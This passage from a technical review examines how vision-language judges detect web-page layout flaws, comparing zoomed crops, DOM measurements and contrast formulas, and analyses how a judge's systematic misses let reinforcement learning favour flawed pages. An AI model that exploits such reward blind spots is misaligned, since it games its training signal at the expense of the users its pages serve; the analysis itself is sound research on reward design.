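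This suggests that a close-up may help a judge even when the screenshot arrived at full size. To get most of the benefit, the three models needed small objects enlarged to 6 to 12 times their original width in the first image. Text needed about 4 times, and further enlarging pixels the models had already seen made the results worse.

A crop of the whole row of cards can't be enlarged as much. It is 940 px wide, and Claude 4.7 and later models accept at most 2,576 px, so software can enlarge it by a factor of 2.7. The enlarged row is 6.4 times as wide as it was on the shrunken long page, which is within the useful range for small objects, but only 2.7 times as wide if the model first saw it at full size. A crop of a single gap could be enlarged much more, but it would show nothing to compare the gap with.

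Zooming also turned between 3 and 53 correct answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, benchmark and image size. When the models had to draw their own boxes on images reduced 17-fold, the boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. The targets were mostly small things with names, so the gains may not carry over to targets without names, such as a difference between two gaps.

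### Gains in locating a named element

On interfaces, zooming has helped most clearly in tests where the model has to locate an element described in an instruction. One such test, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, such as programming, design and engineering tools.

*GUI-Lens* (2026) narrows the view in stages and checks the result. It raised GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy on this test from 18.3% to 77.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 26.6% to 72.9%. It also gives the model coordinates of nearby text and components, so cropping may not explain the whole gain. Models that were less accurate when clicking directly improved more.

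*UI-Zoomer* (2026) bases its zoom on how uncertain the model's predictions are. With it, the interface model UI-Venus-7B was right on 61.8% of the instructions. Without zooming, at least one of eight attempts was right on 58.2%, so zooming did more than give the model extra tries. Accuracy rose slightly more for icons (12.5 points) than for text (11.1 points).

The benefit of zooming depends on the size of the screen. UI-Zoomer gained least on ScreenSpot-v2, which has ordinary web and phone screenshots, and *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) reports that zooming in can lower accuracy there. According to the paper, models can already find the elements in these simpler screenshots, so cropping mainly removes context. Many pages that a layout judge evaluates are closer to those in ScreenSpot-v2.

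### Noticing an unnamed flaw

There is much less evidence on unnamed flaws. ScreenProof and DiffSpot gave models whole screenshots and no zoom tool, so neither measured how many more flaws the models would find with close-ups. Both used screenshots small enough to fit within several of the models' image-size limits. For those models, a crop could help by enlarging or isolating a region, but not by restoring pixels lost to downscaling.

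One part of ScreenProof hints that models do better when shown where to look. Sun and colleagues drew a red box around a defect and asked models to name it. Gemini 4 Argon named 59 of 70 correctly, or 84%, although it had found only 38% of the general faults on unmarked pages. For gpt-6.1-sol, the figures were 67% and 45%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because naming a known defect is easier than finding one and guessing the name would score about 17%. The models could also still see the whole page, which a crop would not allow.

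Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualRepair*, focused a model on the relevant region of bug screenshots because large irrelevant areas can distract it. Their system repaired more software issues than earlier systems did. However, the model also had a written bug report, which gave it something to look for.

A direct test would inject flaws of known size and compare whole pages with tiles, crops of single elements and crops of sibling groups. It should also include crops of random regions and keep the number of image tokens equal across conditions, since extra tokens might help on their own. *Loud and Clear* (2026) uses similar controls for questions about documents, comparing enlarged pages, repeated pages, added blank pages and 2 × 2 tiles at the same token budgets. A test of a layout judge would also need pages without flaws in every condition.

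### Combining the whole page with close-ups

Using the whole page and close-ups for different steps keeps some of the advantages of each:

1. Show the judge the whole page. Ask for its sections, groups of siblings and any element that seems different on purpose, such as a featured pricing plan.
2. Crop each group with a margin, enlarge it and ask for faults. For each one, the judge must give a box, the type of fault and the sibling that the element differs from.
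3. Convert the boxes to page coordinates and merge duplicates.
4. In a separate session, show the judge the whole page and a marked crop for each finding. Ask whether the difference exists and whether it could be intentional.
5. Keep only the findings that pass this check.

Parts of this procedure are already in use. MHVF draws a red ring at each predicted location before checking it against the instruction. *MM-WebAgent* (2026), a system that generates web pages, gives its evaluator the whole page, a crop of one image as it appears on the page and, if available, the original image file. The evaluator can then tell whether the image itself is faulty or the page clips or misaligns it.

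Suppose the final check rejects 80% of false findings and keeps 90% of true ones. If the crops produce 16 images, each with a 3% chance of a false finding and never more than one, the check cuts that chance to 0.6% per image. The share of clean pages flagged falls from 39% to 9%. A judge that caught 60% of flawed pages without the check would catch 54% with it. If 20% of pages are flawed, the share of flagged pages that are actually flawed rises from 28% to 60%.

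Those rejection rates are assumptions. A model like DeepEyes, which confirmed its target in nearly every crop, would reject almost nothing. Before relying on the final check, a tester should mix in marks around elements known to be correct and count how many the judge confirms. If the page's code is available, a program can check many of the findings by measuring the elements' boxes.

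## Measuring layout from the DOM and computed styles

Without an image or a vision-language model, a program can use the browser to measure the two gaps in the row of cards as exactly 24 and 28 px. Such measurements catch errors that screenshot judges usually miss, but someone still has to decide which elements to compare and how large a difference counts as a flaw.

### Six checks on one row

Besides bounding boxes and computed styles, scripts in a page can read a container's inner width (clientWidth) and the width of the content inside it (scrollWidth). Suppose the cards sit in a container 936 px wide with no padding, and each has a blue button, rgb(37, 99, 235), with a white 16 px label. Six simple checks then give these results:

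| Check | Rule | Row of cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared top edge | highest and lowest tops differ by at most 0.5 px | 0 px | pass |
| Even gaps | widest and narrowest gaps differ by at most 0.5 px | 28 − 24 = 4 px | fail |
| Overlap | no two cards share any area | 0 px² | pass |
| Overflow | content no wider than its container | 940 px in 936 px | fail |
| Text size | at least 12 px | 16 px | pass |
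| Contrast | at least 4.5 to 1 | 5.17 to 1 | pass |

The row would pass the gap check if both gaps were 28 px. The commercial judges in ScreenProof, by contrast, often flagged pages where all the siblings had changed in the same way.

Another way to measure unevenness is the variance of the gaps, which here is ((24 − 26)² + (28 − 26)²) / 2 = 4 px². But a single error raises the variance less in a longer row. With ten gaps of 24 px and one of 28 px, the variance is only 1.3 px², while the difference between the widest and narrowest gaps is still 4 px.

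Formulas that suit whole layouts can hide small flaws. *LLMs as Layout Designers* (2025), which trains language models to arrange elements on a canvas, bases part of its alignment reward on the variance of the elements' centres. The variance of the cards' horizontal centres is 68,267 px² in the even row and 69,124 px² in the uneven one. The difference is only 1.3% because most of the variance comes from the distance between the cards. The same reward scores overlap as one minus the IoU of two boxes. If the third card covered the last 10 px of the second, the IoU would be 10 / 582, or 0.017, and the pair would still score 0.98 out of 1.

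### The contrast ratio

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) define contrast from the relative luminance of two colours, roughly how much light each gives off. To calculate it, divide each colour's red, green and blue screen values by 255. Each result c then becomes

((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

or c / 12.92 if c is 0.04045 or less. With R, G and B as the three converted values, the luminance is

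L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

and the contrast between a lighter colour 1 and a darker colour 2 is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05).

White has a luminance of 1. The grey #767676 has a value of 118 in all three channels, which gives c = 0.463 and a luminance of 0.1812. Its contrast with white is 1.05 / 0.2312, or 4.54. The grey #777777 has a value of 119, a luminance of 0.1845 and a contrast of 4.48. WCAG's standard level requires a contrast of at least 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text, so for ordinary text #767676 passes and #777777 fails.

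The two greys differ by a Delta E of about 0.4, which is less than people can normally notice, so a judge that treats them alike has not missed a visible difference.

### Where boxes and styles mislead

Some correct designs fail these checks. The overlap check flags a notification badge on an icon, and a test for centred boxes flags an optically centred play triangle.

The CSS transform property, which moves, rotates or resizes an element after layout, can cause errors in measurements from both computed styles and bounding boxes. If a transform halves the size of a 16 px label, its computed font size is still 16 px, so the text-size check passes letters that appear at 8 px. Bounding boxes reflect transforms, but the box around a rotated card is larger than the card. Tilting a 296 × 200 px card by 3 degrees widens its box by about 10 px, or 5 px on each side, which is more than the error in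 the row of cards.

Letters rarely fill their boxes, so a heading and the paragraph below it can have exactly the same left edge in the DOM and still look misaligned. If a font leaves a blank strip to the left of a capital H equal to 6% of the font size, the strip is 3.8 px wide in a 64 px heading and 1 px wide in 16 px text, which puts the two almost 3 px out of line. Similarly, computed letter spacing shows whether a label differs from its siblings but not whether its letters touch, because that also depends on their shapes.

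The DOM has only one box for a canvas, an area that a script paints directly, so a program can't use bounding boxes to detect overlapping labels in a chart drawn there. Text over a photograph has no single background colour to put into the contrast formula, so a program has to sample the pixels behind the letters.

Even when the DOM describes an element correctly, another element may cover it. *AesCode*, which trains models to write posters, slides and dashboards as code, shows a GPT-5.5 design in which a message band hides part of a chart. The automatic chart check gave the chart full marks because its structure and data were correct. A program could catch this by looking up which element is on top at several points of the chart, but only if the programmer had anticipated the problem.

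### One page at several widths

A page that passes every check on a laptop may fail on a phone. On a screen 390 px wide, the three cards should form a column, so the gap check has to compare vertical distances. If the cards stay in a row, the third ends 574 px beyond the edge of the screen.

In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight tools reproduce web designs as code, then opened the pages in nine combinations of device and browser. In their main sample, 68% of 203 generated pages had a visible failure in at least one combination, compared with 40% of 60 pages written by people. Almost all of these failures appeared only when the device changed, and just 1% of the generated pages failed only when the browser changed.

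On 46% of the failing pages, the generated code lacked a correct viewport tag, the line of HTML that sets the layout width on phones. Without it, a phone's browser typically lays the page out about 980 px wide and shrinks it to fit the screen. On a 390 px screen, 16 px text then appears at about 6.4 px, although its computed font size is still 16 px.

XCompat compares each rendering with the same page in desktop Chrome. It takes DOM measurements, such as overflow, overlap and aspect ratio, and searches the screenshots for large blank areas. Because XCompat looks for changes in overlap, it should not flag a badge that covers the corner of an icon on both devices. However, it also misses a 4 px error that appears on both.

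On 408 pairs of renderings that Guo and colleagues held out for testing, XCompat found 88 of the 99 failures and wrongly flagged 8 of the 309 sound pairs. ReDeCheck, an older tool that analyses how a layout changes as the window is resized, found 65 of the failures and wrongly flagged 125 sound pairs, so measuring geometry can still produce many false alarms. All the pages were static, and most of the failures disrupted the whole page, which makes them easier to detect than an uneven gap.

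### Thresholds and groups are design decisions

A tolerance of 0.5 px works for identical cards, but it would be too strict for hand-placed illustrations. A tolerance of 5 px would pass the row with the 4 px error.

XCompat missed five cases of content running past the screen edge because its thresholds were set too cautiously. Its false alarms came from small coordinate shifts that the annotators considered negligible. Small changes to three of its other thresholds did not affect any verdict, probably because most of the failures were far from the cut-offs.

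The program must also determine which elements belong together. It could group elements that have the same parent and CSS class, but a generator may give each card its own class or wrapper. If the program groups an evenly spaced row of three cards with a sidebar 64 px to their right, the gaps are 24, 24 and 64 px, and the row fails the spacing check. If the program groups only elements of equal size, it may leave out a pricing plan that a designer enlarged on purpose and miss a real error in that plan's position.

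A design system can settle some of these questions in advance. If a team allows only gaps of 8, 16, 24 and 32 px, a program can flag a 28 px gap as wrong without comparing it with the gap next to it. But a person chose those values, and a request such as "build me a booking page" does not include any.

### WebRenderBench: measuring against a target page

*WebRenderBench* (Lai, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these decisions by comparing each generated page with a target. The model is given a screenshot of an existing page and must write code that reproduces it. The benchmark, released in October 2025, contains about 45,100 company home pages, half for training and half for testing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B screened out pages with large blank areas or overlapping elements, so any flaws it missed may remain in the targets.

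A script opens both pages in a browser and compares them in four steps:

1. Match the elements. Two elements match if their text is more than 80% similar, and position and size decide between several candidates. Elements without text match by position and size alone, unless their sizes differ by more than a threshold of 10.
2. Score position. A matched pair scores zero if the two elements are in different parts of the page, for example if one is left of the centre line and the other crosses it. Otherwise its score is (1 − Δx / half the window's width) × (1 − Δy / half its height), where Δx and Δy are the differences between the left edges and between the top edges.
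3. Score groups. For each element, the script counts the elements that lie on its edges or centre lines. The group earns credit only if the count is the same on both pages.
4. Score style. The script compares properties such as text colour, background colour, font size and corner radius, and averages the results.

Elements that repeat, such as list items, have less weight than unique ones. The reward is

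R = 0.6 × position + 0.2 × groups + 0.2 × style.

The browser measures the third card's position exactly, but the 4 px error barely changes this reward. In a window 1,440 px wide, the card's position score is 1 − 4 / 720, or 0.994. On a page with 100 equally weighted elements, the error lowers the position part of the reward by about 0.00003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group score is unlikely to change either, since a 4 px shift rarely alters which elements lie on a line.

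Lai and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 of the pages. The table gives percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4.1-mini for comparison. The researchers measured a page's complexity by its number of elements, counting repeated items once.

| Distinct elements | Score | Before training | After training | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Position | 13.1 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
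| | Groups | 40.1 | 60.3 | 48.8 |
| | Style | 37.1 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| 50–100 | Position | 7.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| | Groups | 29.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| | Style | 25.0 | 30.9 | 36.6 |
| 400 or more | Position | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| | Groups | 13.0 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| | Style | 12.2 | 17.2 | 24.1 |

Training improved every score. The model beat GPT-4.1-mini on all three scores for the simplest pages, but only on the group score for the others.

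Much of the gain probably came from more complete pages rather than finer alignment. Before training, fewer than a quarter of the elements that the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model generated had a match on the target page, and training roughly doubled that share. Since an element's colour can match only if the element exists, this would also explain why rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model for position alone raised its style score on the simplest pages from 37% to 45%.

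Three front-end developers rated how closely pages matched their targets, on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave the trained 3-billion-parameter model 5.6 for layout, up from 4.2 before training, and gave the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 4.8. Training on the style score alone nearly doubled the measured style score on the simplest pages, from 22% to 42%, but the developers rated that version's style slightly lower than the untrained model's, at 4.3 against 4.5. The number of rated pages is not reported, so this is only weak evidence that the style formula does not capture what people notice.

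### Adding measurements to a judge's score

The simplest way to combine measurements with a judge is a weighted sum, in which a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *WebGrader*, define the reward as

R = 0.7 × 5I + 0.3 × A

where I is the weighted share of required interactions that work and A is a judge's appearance score from 0 to 5. If a page has five equally important interactions, breaking one costs 0.7 points. A generator could make up that loss by raising the appearance score by 2.3 points. In the other direction, one more working button outweighs almost any layout flaw.

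WebGrader infers from the user's request which interactions a site needs, then writes and runs browser tests for them. A language model decides from the recorded evidence whether each test passed. In a trial with 160 planted faults and 20 clean pages, WebGrader found 136 of the faults (85%) and wrongly rejected one clean page. A rule-based grader found 20% of the faults.

Chen and colleagues compared WebGrader with a less accurate test script in otherwise identical training runs. WebGrader's more accurate measurement of function raised the share of functions that worked from 44.1% to 52.0% but barely changed the appearance score, which rose from 3.46 to 3.48. Adding a judge's appearance score to a reward based only on a model that operates the page raised the appearance score more, from 3.15 to 3.43.

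Adding scores together can also leave a measurement that varies little with almost no influence. Suppose four attempts have function scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and spacing scores of 0.98, 1, 0.98 and 1. If training adds the two scores, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the attempts get −1.02, −0.98, 0.98 and 1.02, so spacing barely affects the result. AesCode rescales each score separately before averaging, which would give −1, 0, 0 and 1. Spacing then counts as much as function, and a broken page with perfect spacing ties with a working page whose spacing is slightly off. Separate rescaling raised the visual score of AesCode's smaller model from 70.7 to 75.8, but it can also magnify trivial differences, as it does in this example.

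### Pass-or-fail gates

A gate multiplies the whole reward by 0 or 1, so a high judge's score cannot make up for a failed check. *WebVibe* (2026), on generating interactive websites, uses

R = g × (0.5F + 0.5V)

where g is 1 only if the page is complete, runs without errors and shows visible content. F is the share of functional checks that pass, and V is a judge's score for similarity to reference screenshots. A page with F = 1 and V = 0.6 earns 0.8, and the same page with a fatal error earns nothing. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, similarly multiply a weighted checklist, which includes both program checks and a judge's scores, by a test of whether the application builds and renders.

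These gates test whether a page runs, not whether its layout is sound. An overlap gate would give a page with a well-designed notification badge a zero, the same score as a blank page. Gates therefore suit faults that are unacceptable in any design and that a program almost never reports by mistake. An uneven gap is better treated as grounds for a small deduction or as a finding for a judge to review.

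### Giving the numbers to the judge as text

A model that cannot see the difference between two gaps in a screenshot can still compare them if it is given their sizes as text, such as "gap 1: 24 px, gap 2: 28 px". It then only has to decide whether the difference is a fault. The checklist judge in *RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark of web development from visual references, uses both screenshots and measured facts, including pixels of overflow, dominant colours and font families. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* numbers the elements on the screenshot and lists data about each in text, so the model can match the data to a place on the page.

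Guo and colleagues tested two models on the same 408 pairs as XCompat, first with the DOM data alone and then with screenshots added. These counts follow from their published rates:

| Model and input | Failures found (of 99) | False alarms (of 309) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, DOM | 80 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, DOM and screenshots | 88 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DOM | 80 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DOM and screenshots | 67 | 18 |

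With screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight more failures but raised 30 more false alarms, while Claude did worse on both counts. The researchers suspect that conspicuous but harmless visual differences distracted the models. The task favours text because a missing viewport tag or an overflow is explicit in the DOM data, while a crowded page or touching letters may not be.

The experiment also does not show how much measurements help a judge that already has the screenshot. A tester could find out by giving the same judge each screenshot with no measurements, with the correct measurements, and with measurements from another page. If the judge reported an uneven row whenever the listed gaps were unequal, including when the gaps in the screenshot were equal, it would be repeating the measurements without checking them against the screenshot.

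### How much geometry adds in training

AesCode provides one of the few comparisons that separate layout measurements from a judge's score. One measurement compares the positions of text blocks with those in a reference image, and another compares the distribution of white space. The table shows how the visual score of AesCode's 8-billion-parameter model changed with different rewards. A vision-language model produced this score by answering a checklist of questions about each design.

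| Training | Visual score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 65.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning with basic checks | 66.6 |
| Basic checks, text positions and white space | 68.1 |
| The same, plus one overall judge's score | 68.9 |
| The same, with a judge's checklist instead of the overall score | 75.8 |

The two layout measurements added 1.5 points, and the judge's checklist added another 7.7. The 1.5 points probably understate the value of geometry, because the basic checks already cover whether content stays within the canvas. The final score also comes from a checklist similar in form to the one used as a reward, which may favour that reward. *AesCode* does not report a run with the judge's checklist but without the layout measurements, so it is unclear how much the measurements add when the checklist is also used.

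Measurements did much better in *AeSlides* (2026), which trains models to write presentation slides. It measures four categories of layout problem and reports that the measurements identified problems more accurately and efficiently than vision-language judges did. Training on them also produced better slides than training on a model's scores, according to both the paper's metrics and human ratings. The contrast with AesCode may arise because AeSlides rewards the absence of particular layout faults, while AesCode rewards similarity to one reference and tests overall content and style as well as layout.

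In *GeoSVG-RL* (2026), a paper on generating diagrams, removing the reward for correct connections lowered the connection score from 90.4 to 72.8 but affected the other geometric scores less. Similarly, a model may improve little at spacing elements evenly unless the reward measures the gaps. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to write slides and interactive lessons, uses rules to score measurable qualities and a judge to score subjective ones. With that division, a rule could penalise the 4 px error, and the judge would decide whether the row suits the page.

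## How missed flaws distort a reward

A generator trained on a judge's scores may keep the layout flaws that the judge misses, and may even produce more of them. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Judges miss some kinds of flaw systematically.
2. People care about those flaws.
3. A generator's attempts at the same request differ in whether they contain them.
4. Training finds whatever the reward leaves unpunished and amplifies it.

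Each premise faces a serious objection, and the fourth probably holds only in a weaker form.

### Random and systematic misses

One objection to the first premise is that a judge's misses may be random. If a judge overlooks a crooked row on one page but catches one on the next, flawed pages still score lower on average, and training still discourages the flaw.

In ScreenProof, the misses depended on the kind of flaw. Gemini 4 Argon found 86% of the broken words but only 17% of the touching letters. Random misses would affect all kinds of flaw about equally.

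It is less clear how random the misses are within one kind of flaw. Argon might have a 17% chance of detecting touching letters on any page, or it might always detect them on the same 17% of pages. Repeating the judgement would show which. With five independent tries per page, it would detect 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%, of the flaws at least once in the first case, but still only 17% in the second. Averaging several scores per page therefore reduces random noise in the reward but does not correct for flaws the model always misses.

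### Whether small flaws change what people prefer

The objection to the second premise is that people choose between pages mainly on whether they work, so a reward that ignores small layout flaws, such as a 4 px error, loses almost nothing. *WebDevJudge* (October 2025) is a useful test of this view because its labels come from people who used the pages.

Li and colleagues started with 10,501 requests, each with two generated pages and a user's vote. They filtered these to 1,713, sampled 700 of those, and discarded 46 by hand. Annotators preferred the first page in 269 of the remaining 654 pairs and the second in 276, and called 109 ties.

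The checklists that sharply raised agreement were rubrics structured as trees of yes-or-no checks. Rubrics written by a model worked nearly as well as those written by people, as the table shows (in per cent).

| Comparison | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Experts and original users, no rubric | 53.0 | 77.4 |
| Two experts, rubric written by people | 92.0 | 95.5 |
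| Rubric written by a model | 90.0 | 95.1 |

The first two rows come from 100 pairs and the others from 50, so the size of the improvement is approximate. The rubrics may also have changed what was being judged. Each check covers whether the page implements something specific, such as a user's picture on a profile card, and people can agree on that without agreeing on whether the card is well spaced.

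GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement with the labels of any judge, 70%, when it saw both the code and the screenshots. Five judges scored between 59% and 62% with only the screenshots and between 65% and 70% with only the code. Adding the screenshots to the code raised their scores by at most 2.6 points. This fits the view that missed visual flaws add only minor noise to a reward, although the judges may have made poor use of the screenshots.

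The annotation guidelines support the same view. They rank complete functionality above looks unless the user asked for a design, and use looks to choose between two well-made pages. But in *WebUIProof*, eight commercial models from 2024 and 2025 produced general web pages that failed to build or render 30% to 47% of the time, and an uneven gap hardly matters on a page that does not open.

However, Li and colleagues removed requests that scored below 8 out of 10 for interaction, which favours function. In their scoring instructions, a site for selling craft chocolate bars gets a 5, so they would have excluded it, though looks probably matter most on that kind of page.

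A small flaw changes more choices between pages when the pages are close in quality. Suppose the difference in quality between two pages is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to +10 points, and an uneven row lowers a page's quality by half a point. Adding the row to one page changes the winner only if that page was ahead by less than half a point, which happens in 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%, of pairs. If both pages are good and never differ by more than 2 points, the share is 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%, which is five times as high. Small flaws should therefore matter more as generators improve.

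*WebDevJudge* cannot supply the real figures, because its pairs differ in many ways at once. In other tests, DesignBench annotators labelled alignment more often than any other issue, and people in OddGridBench located 78% of the icons that had shifted by a few pixels. These results show that people can see such errors and call them faults, but not that they would choose another page because of them. A researcher could test this by adding a measured offset to the winning page in existing pairs and counting how many votes change.

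### Whether attempts differ

Training can only select among the pages that the generator produces, so the third premise fails for any flaw that appears in every attempt or in none.

It may often fail for uneven gaps, because in modern CSS one rule on a container can make every gap in a row equal. *WebUIProof* also instructs its generators to use Tailwind classes and avoid arbitrary values, which rules out many odd sizes.

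On the other hand, rare flaws still appear in many groups of attempts. If each attempt has probability q of containing the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight includes both flawed and sound pages is

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

The expected share of mixed groups is 57% when q is 10% and 8% when q is 1%. Real attempts at the same request are probably more alike than this calculation assumes, so fewer groups would be mixed.

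Developers often increase the variety on purpose. The training method in *WebUIProof* draws three candidates per request at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the generator's choices are) and keeps the one with the highest reward. This raised final accuracy on interaction tests from 36.8% with a single candidate to 41.8%. The experiment did not measure how much the candidates differed in spacing, but anyone with the pages could measure this from their bounding boxes.

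Even a good judge can also achieve less when the generator's attempts vary too little. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of training mathematically and found that it cannot create a type of solution that the model never samples. If a generator always misplaces the third card, a perfect judge would lower all eight scores equally, and there would be no better attempt for training to reinforce.

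### What is left of a penalty

Suppose a judge takes c points off a page when it reports a flaw. Let h be the share of flawed pages that lose the points and f the share of clean pages that do. Flawed pages lose ch points on average and clean pages lose cf, so the average gap between them is

ch − cf = c(h − f).

With a penalty of c = 4 points, a hit rate of h = 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.18, flawed pages lose 1.60 points on average and clean pages lose 0.72. The gap is 0.88 points, compared with 4 for a perfect judge. A judge that flags every page has 100% recall but a gap of zero, because clean pages lose as much as flawed ones.

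The 40% and 18% are roughly Argon's results in ScreenProof, but they do not fit the formula exactly. ScreenProof's recall counts only faults that the judge boxed correctly, while a reward might also deduct points when the box is wrong. If false alarms are as common on flawed pages as on clean ones, a flawed page loses points with probability 1 − 0.60 × 0.82, or 51%. The average gap between clean and flawed pages is then 4 × (0.51 − 0.18), or about 1.3 points, still only a third of the full penalty.

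The gap also differs by kind of flaw. In ScreenProof's text test, where Argon flagged 32% of clean pages, the same calculation would give a gap of about 2.3 points for broken words but only 0.5 for touching letters. Raising the penalty for all flaws would not change this ratio, and clean pages would lose more points to false alarms.

### Group-relative advantage in three cases

Like ReLook, *WebVibe* scores each attempt relative to the others at the same request. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts each reward rᵢ into a group-relative advantage:

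Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

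The table shows groups of four attempts, two with an even row of cards and two with the 4 px error.

| Case | Scores, even rows | Scores, uneven rows | Advantages, even rows | Advantages, uneven rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees no difference | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Judge flags an uneven row | 7, 7 | 3, 7 | 0.58, 0.58 | −1.73, 0.58 |
| Judge flags an even row by mistake | 3, 7 | 7, 7 | −1.73, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.58 |
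| Uneven rows come with a rewarded feature | 7, 7 | 8, 8 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

When all attempts in a group get the same score, each one equals the average, so the group provides no useful advantage. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) makes this point about groups in which every answer is correct. The result for spacing is much the same when scores vary for reasons unrelated to it. Individual attempts still gain or lose, but evenly spaced rows do no better on average than uneven ones.

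The two middle rows of the table show the same judge getting one group right and another wrong. If a judge with h = 0.40, f = 0.18 and independent errors scores groups of four even and four uneven rows, the binomial formula implies that it penalises more uneven rows than even ones in 63% of groups, equal numbers in 24%, and more even rows in 13%. Training therefore moves in the right direction on balance, but many steps contribute nothing or move it the wrong way.

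**Pressure towards the flaw.** Suppose some attempts add photographs to the cards, which earns an extra point from the judge but pushes the third card out of place. A plain page with an even row scores 7 − 4 × 0.18 = 6.28 on average. A page with photographs and an uneven row scores 8 − 4 × 0.40 = 6.40, so training favours the flawed page. A judge that made no errors would give these pages 7 and 4. In general, when a feature worth b points causes the flaw, training favours the flawed page if b is greater than c(h − f).

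This third case arises only when the flaw and the feature occur together. If some attempts have both photographs and even gaps, their scores average 7.28, higher than those of both other types. Training then teaches the model to add photographs and, more slowly, to keep the gaps even.

### How much current rewards depend on looks

The composite reward in *WebUIProof* gives a weight of 0.6 to the visual score, 0.3 to the interaction tests and 0.1 to measures of the code. That appears to make looks the main part of the reward, but spacing is a small part of the visual score. The judge's rubric runs from 0 to 5 points and takes off 0.3 for inconsistent spacing or misalignment. If dividing by 5 turns this into the score from 0 to 1 that enters the reward, the deduction lowers the total by

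0.6 × 0.3 / 5 = 0.036.

One failed action out of eight in the interaction tests lowers the reward by 0.3 / 8, or 0.0375. A flaw lowers it by about the same amount, 0.036, but only if the judge notices the flaw. With h − f at 0.22, the average difference in reward falls to about 0.008.

The rubric could also reward additions that introduce flaws, because it gives up to 2 points for visible components. A page with one to three buttons or inputs earns between 0.5 and 1 point, and a page with four to eight components in several sections earns between 1 and 1.5. A generator that adds a badly spaced row of cards could gain 0.5 points and lose 0.3, raising its score even if the judge detected the error.

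When the researchers moved weight from the visual score to the interaction tests, the share of fully successful tests rose from about 28% to 37%. A visual weight of 0.8 gave the best visual score, about 0.70, and they settled on 0.6 as a compromise. These experiments did not track spacing separately. A larger visual weight also cannot make the judge detect more flaws, because it only increases the effect of the judge's correct detections and false alarms on the reward.

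*WebVibe* weights function and appearance equally, but only on pages that render. For the visual score, Qwen3.8-27B compares blocks of each page state with a reference screenshot. A state might be one page of the site or the view after a click. The score is the average over all states, and a state that the tests cannot reach gets zero.

Suppose a site has five states with ten equally weighted blocks each, and the judge takes 0.2 off one block's score for the uneven row. The visual score falls by 0.2 / 50 = 0.004 and the reward by 0.002. If a broken link makes one otherwise perfect state unreachable, the visual score falls by 0.2 and the reward by 0.1, which is fifty times as much. The failed functional check lowers the reward further.

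On Vision2Web L2, a separate test of 66 website projects, 100 steps of GRPO training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's visual score from 21.2 to 36.2. On *WebVibe*'s own benchmark, the score rose only from 77.1 to 79.0. Before this training, the model often got stuck repeating code on Vision2Web and hit the length limit before finishing the page. The training discouraged this by giving unfinished pages a reward of zero. Much of the Vision2Web gain probably came from finishing more pages, and neither benchmark's score shows whether spacing improved.

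### When dividing by the spread enlarges noise

Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives every group whose scores differ an update of similar size, however small the differences. Scores of 7.00, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.01 produce advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do scores of 3, 3, 8 and 8. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per group, only the sign of the difference between their scores remains.

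Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained image generators with models that score one picture at a time and often give similar pictures nearly identical scores. The size of the training update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, so when scores are close together, negligible differences have a large effect on training. The scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. The experiments did not cover web pages, but a screenshot judge that scores eight similar pages between 7.0 and 7.1 would create the same conditions.

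The division also enlarges real differences. If a judge correctly takes 0.3 points off half the pages in an otherwise identical group, those pages get an advantage of −1. In a group that also includes broken pages and has a standard deviation of 3, the same 0.3 points would change an advantage by only 0.1. Small layout flaws and the judge's own noise therefore both have the most influence in groups of nearly equal pages. Whether the division helps depends on whether the flaws change the scores more than the noise does.

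One remedy is to replace scores with comparisons. *Pref-GRPO* compares every pair of pictures in a group and uses each picture's win rate as its reward. Win rates spread out more than clustered scores, and the judge no longer has to use a numerical scale consistently. The method raised the overall result on the researchers' own benchmark by 5.8 percentage points.

Comparisons bring their own errors, though. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two web pages, GPT-4.1 kept its verdict only 83% to 85% of the time. In most of the other cases, it chose whichever page came second. If a judge can't tell an even row from an uneven one, a bias like this could determine the win rate, and the reward would still appear to show a clear preference. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results would remove the effect of order, but the judge would still miss the uneven row.

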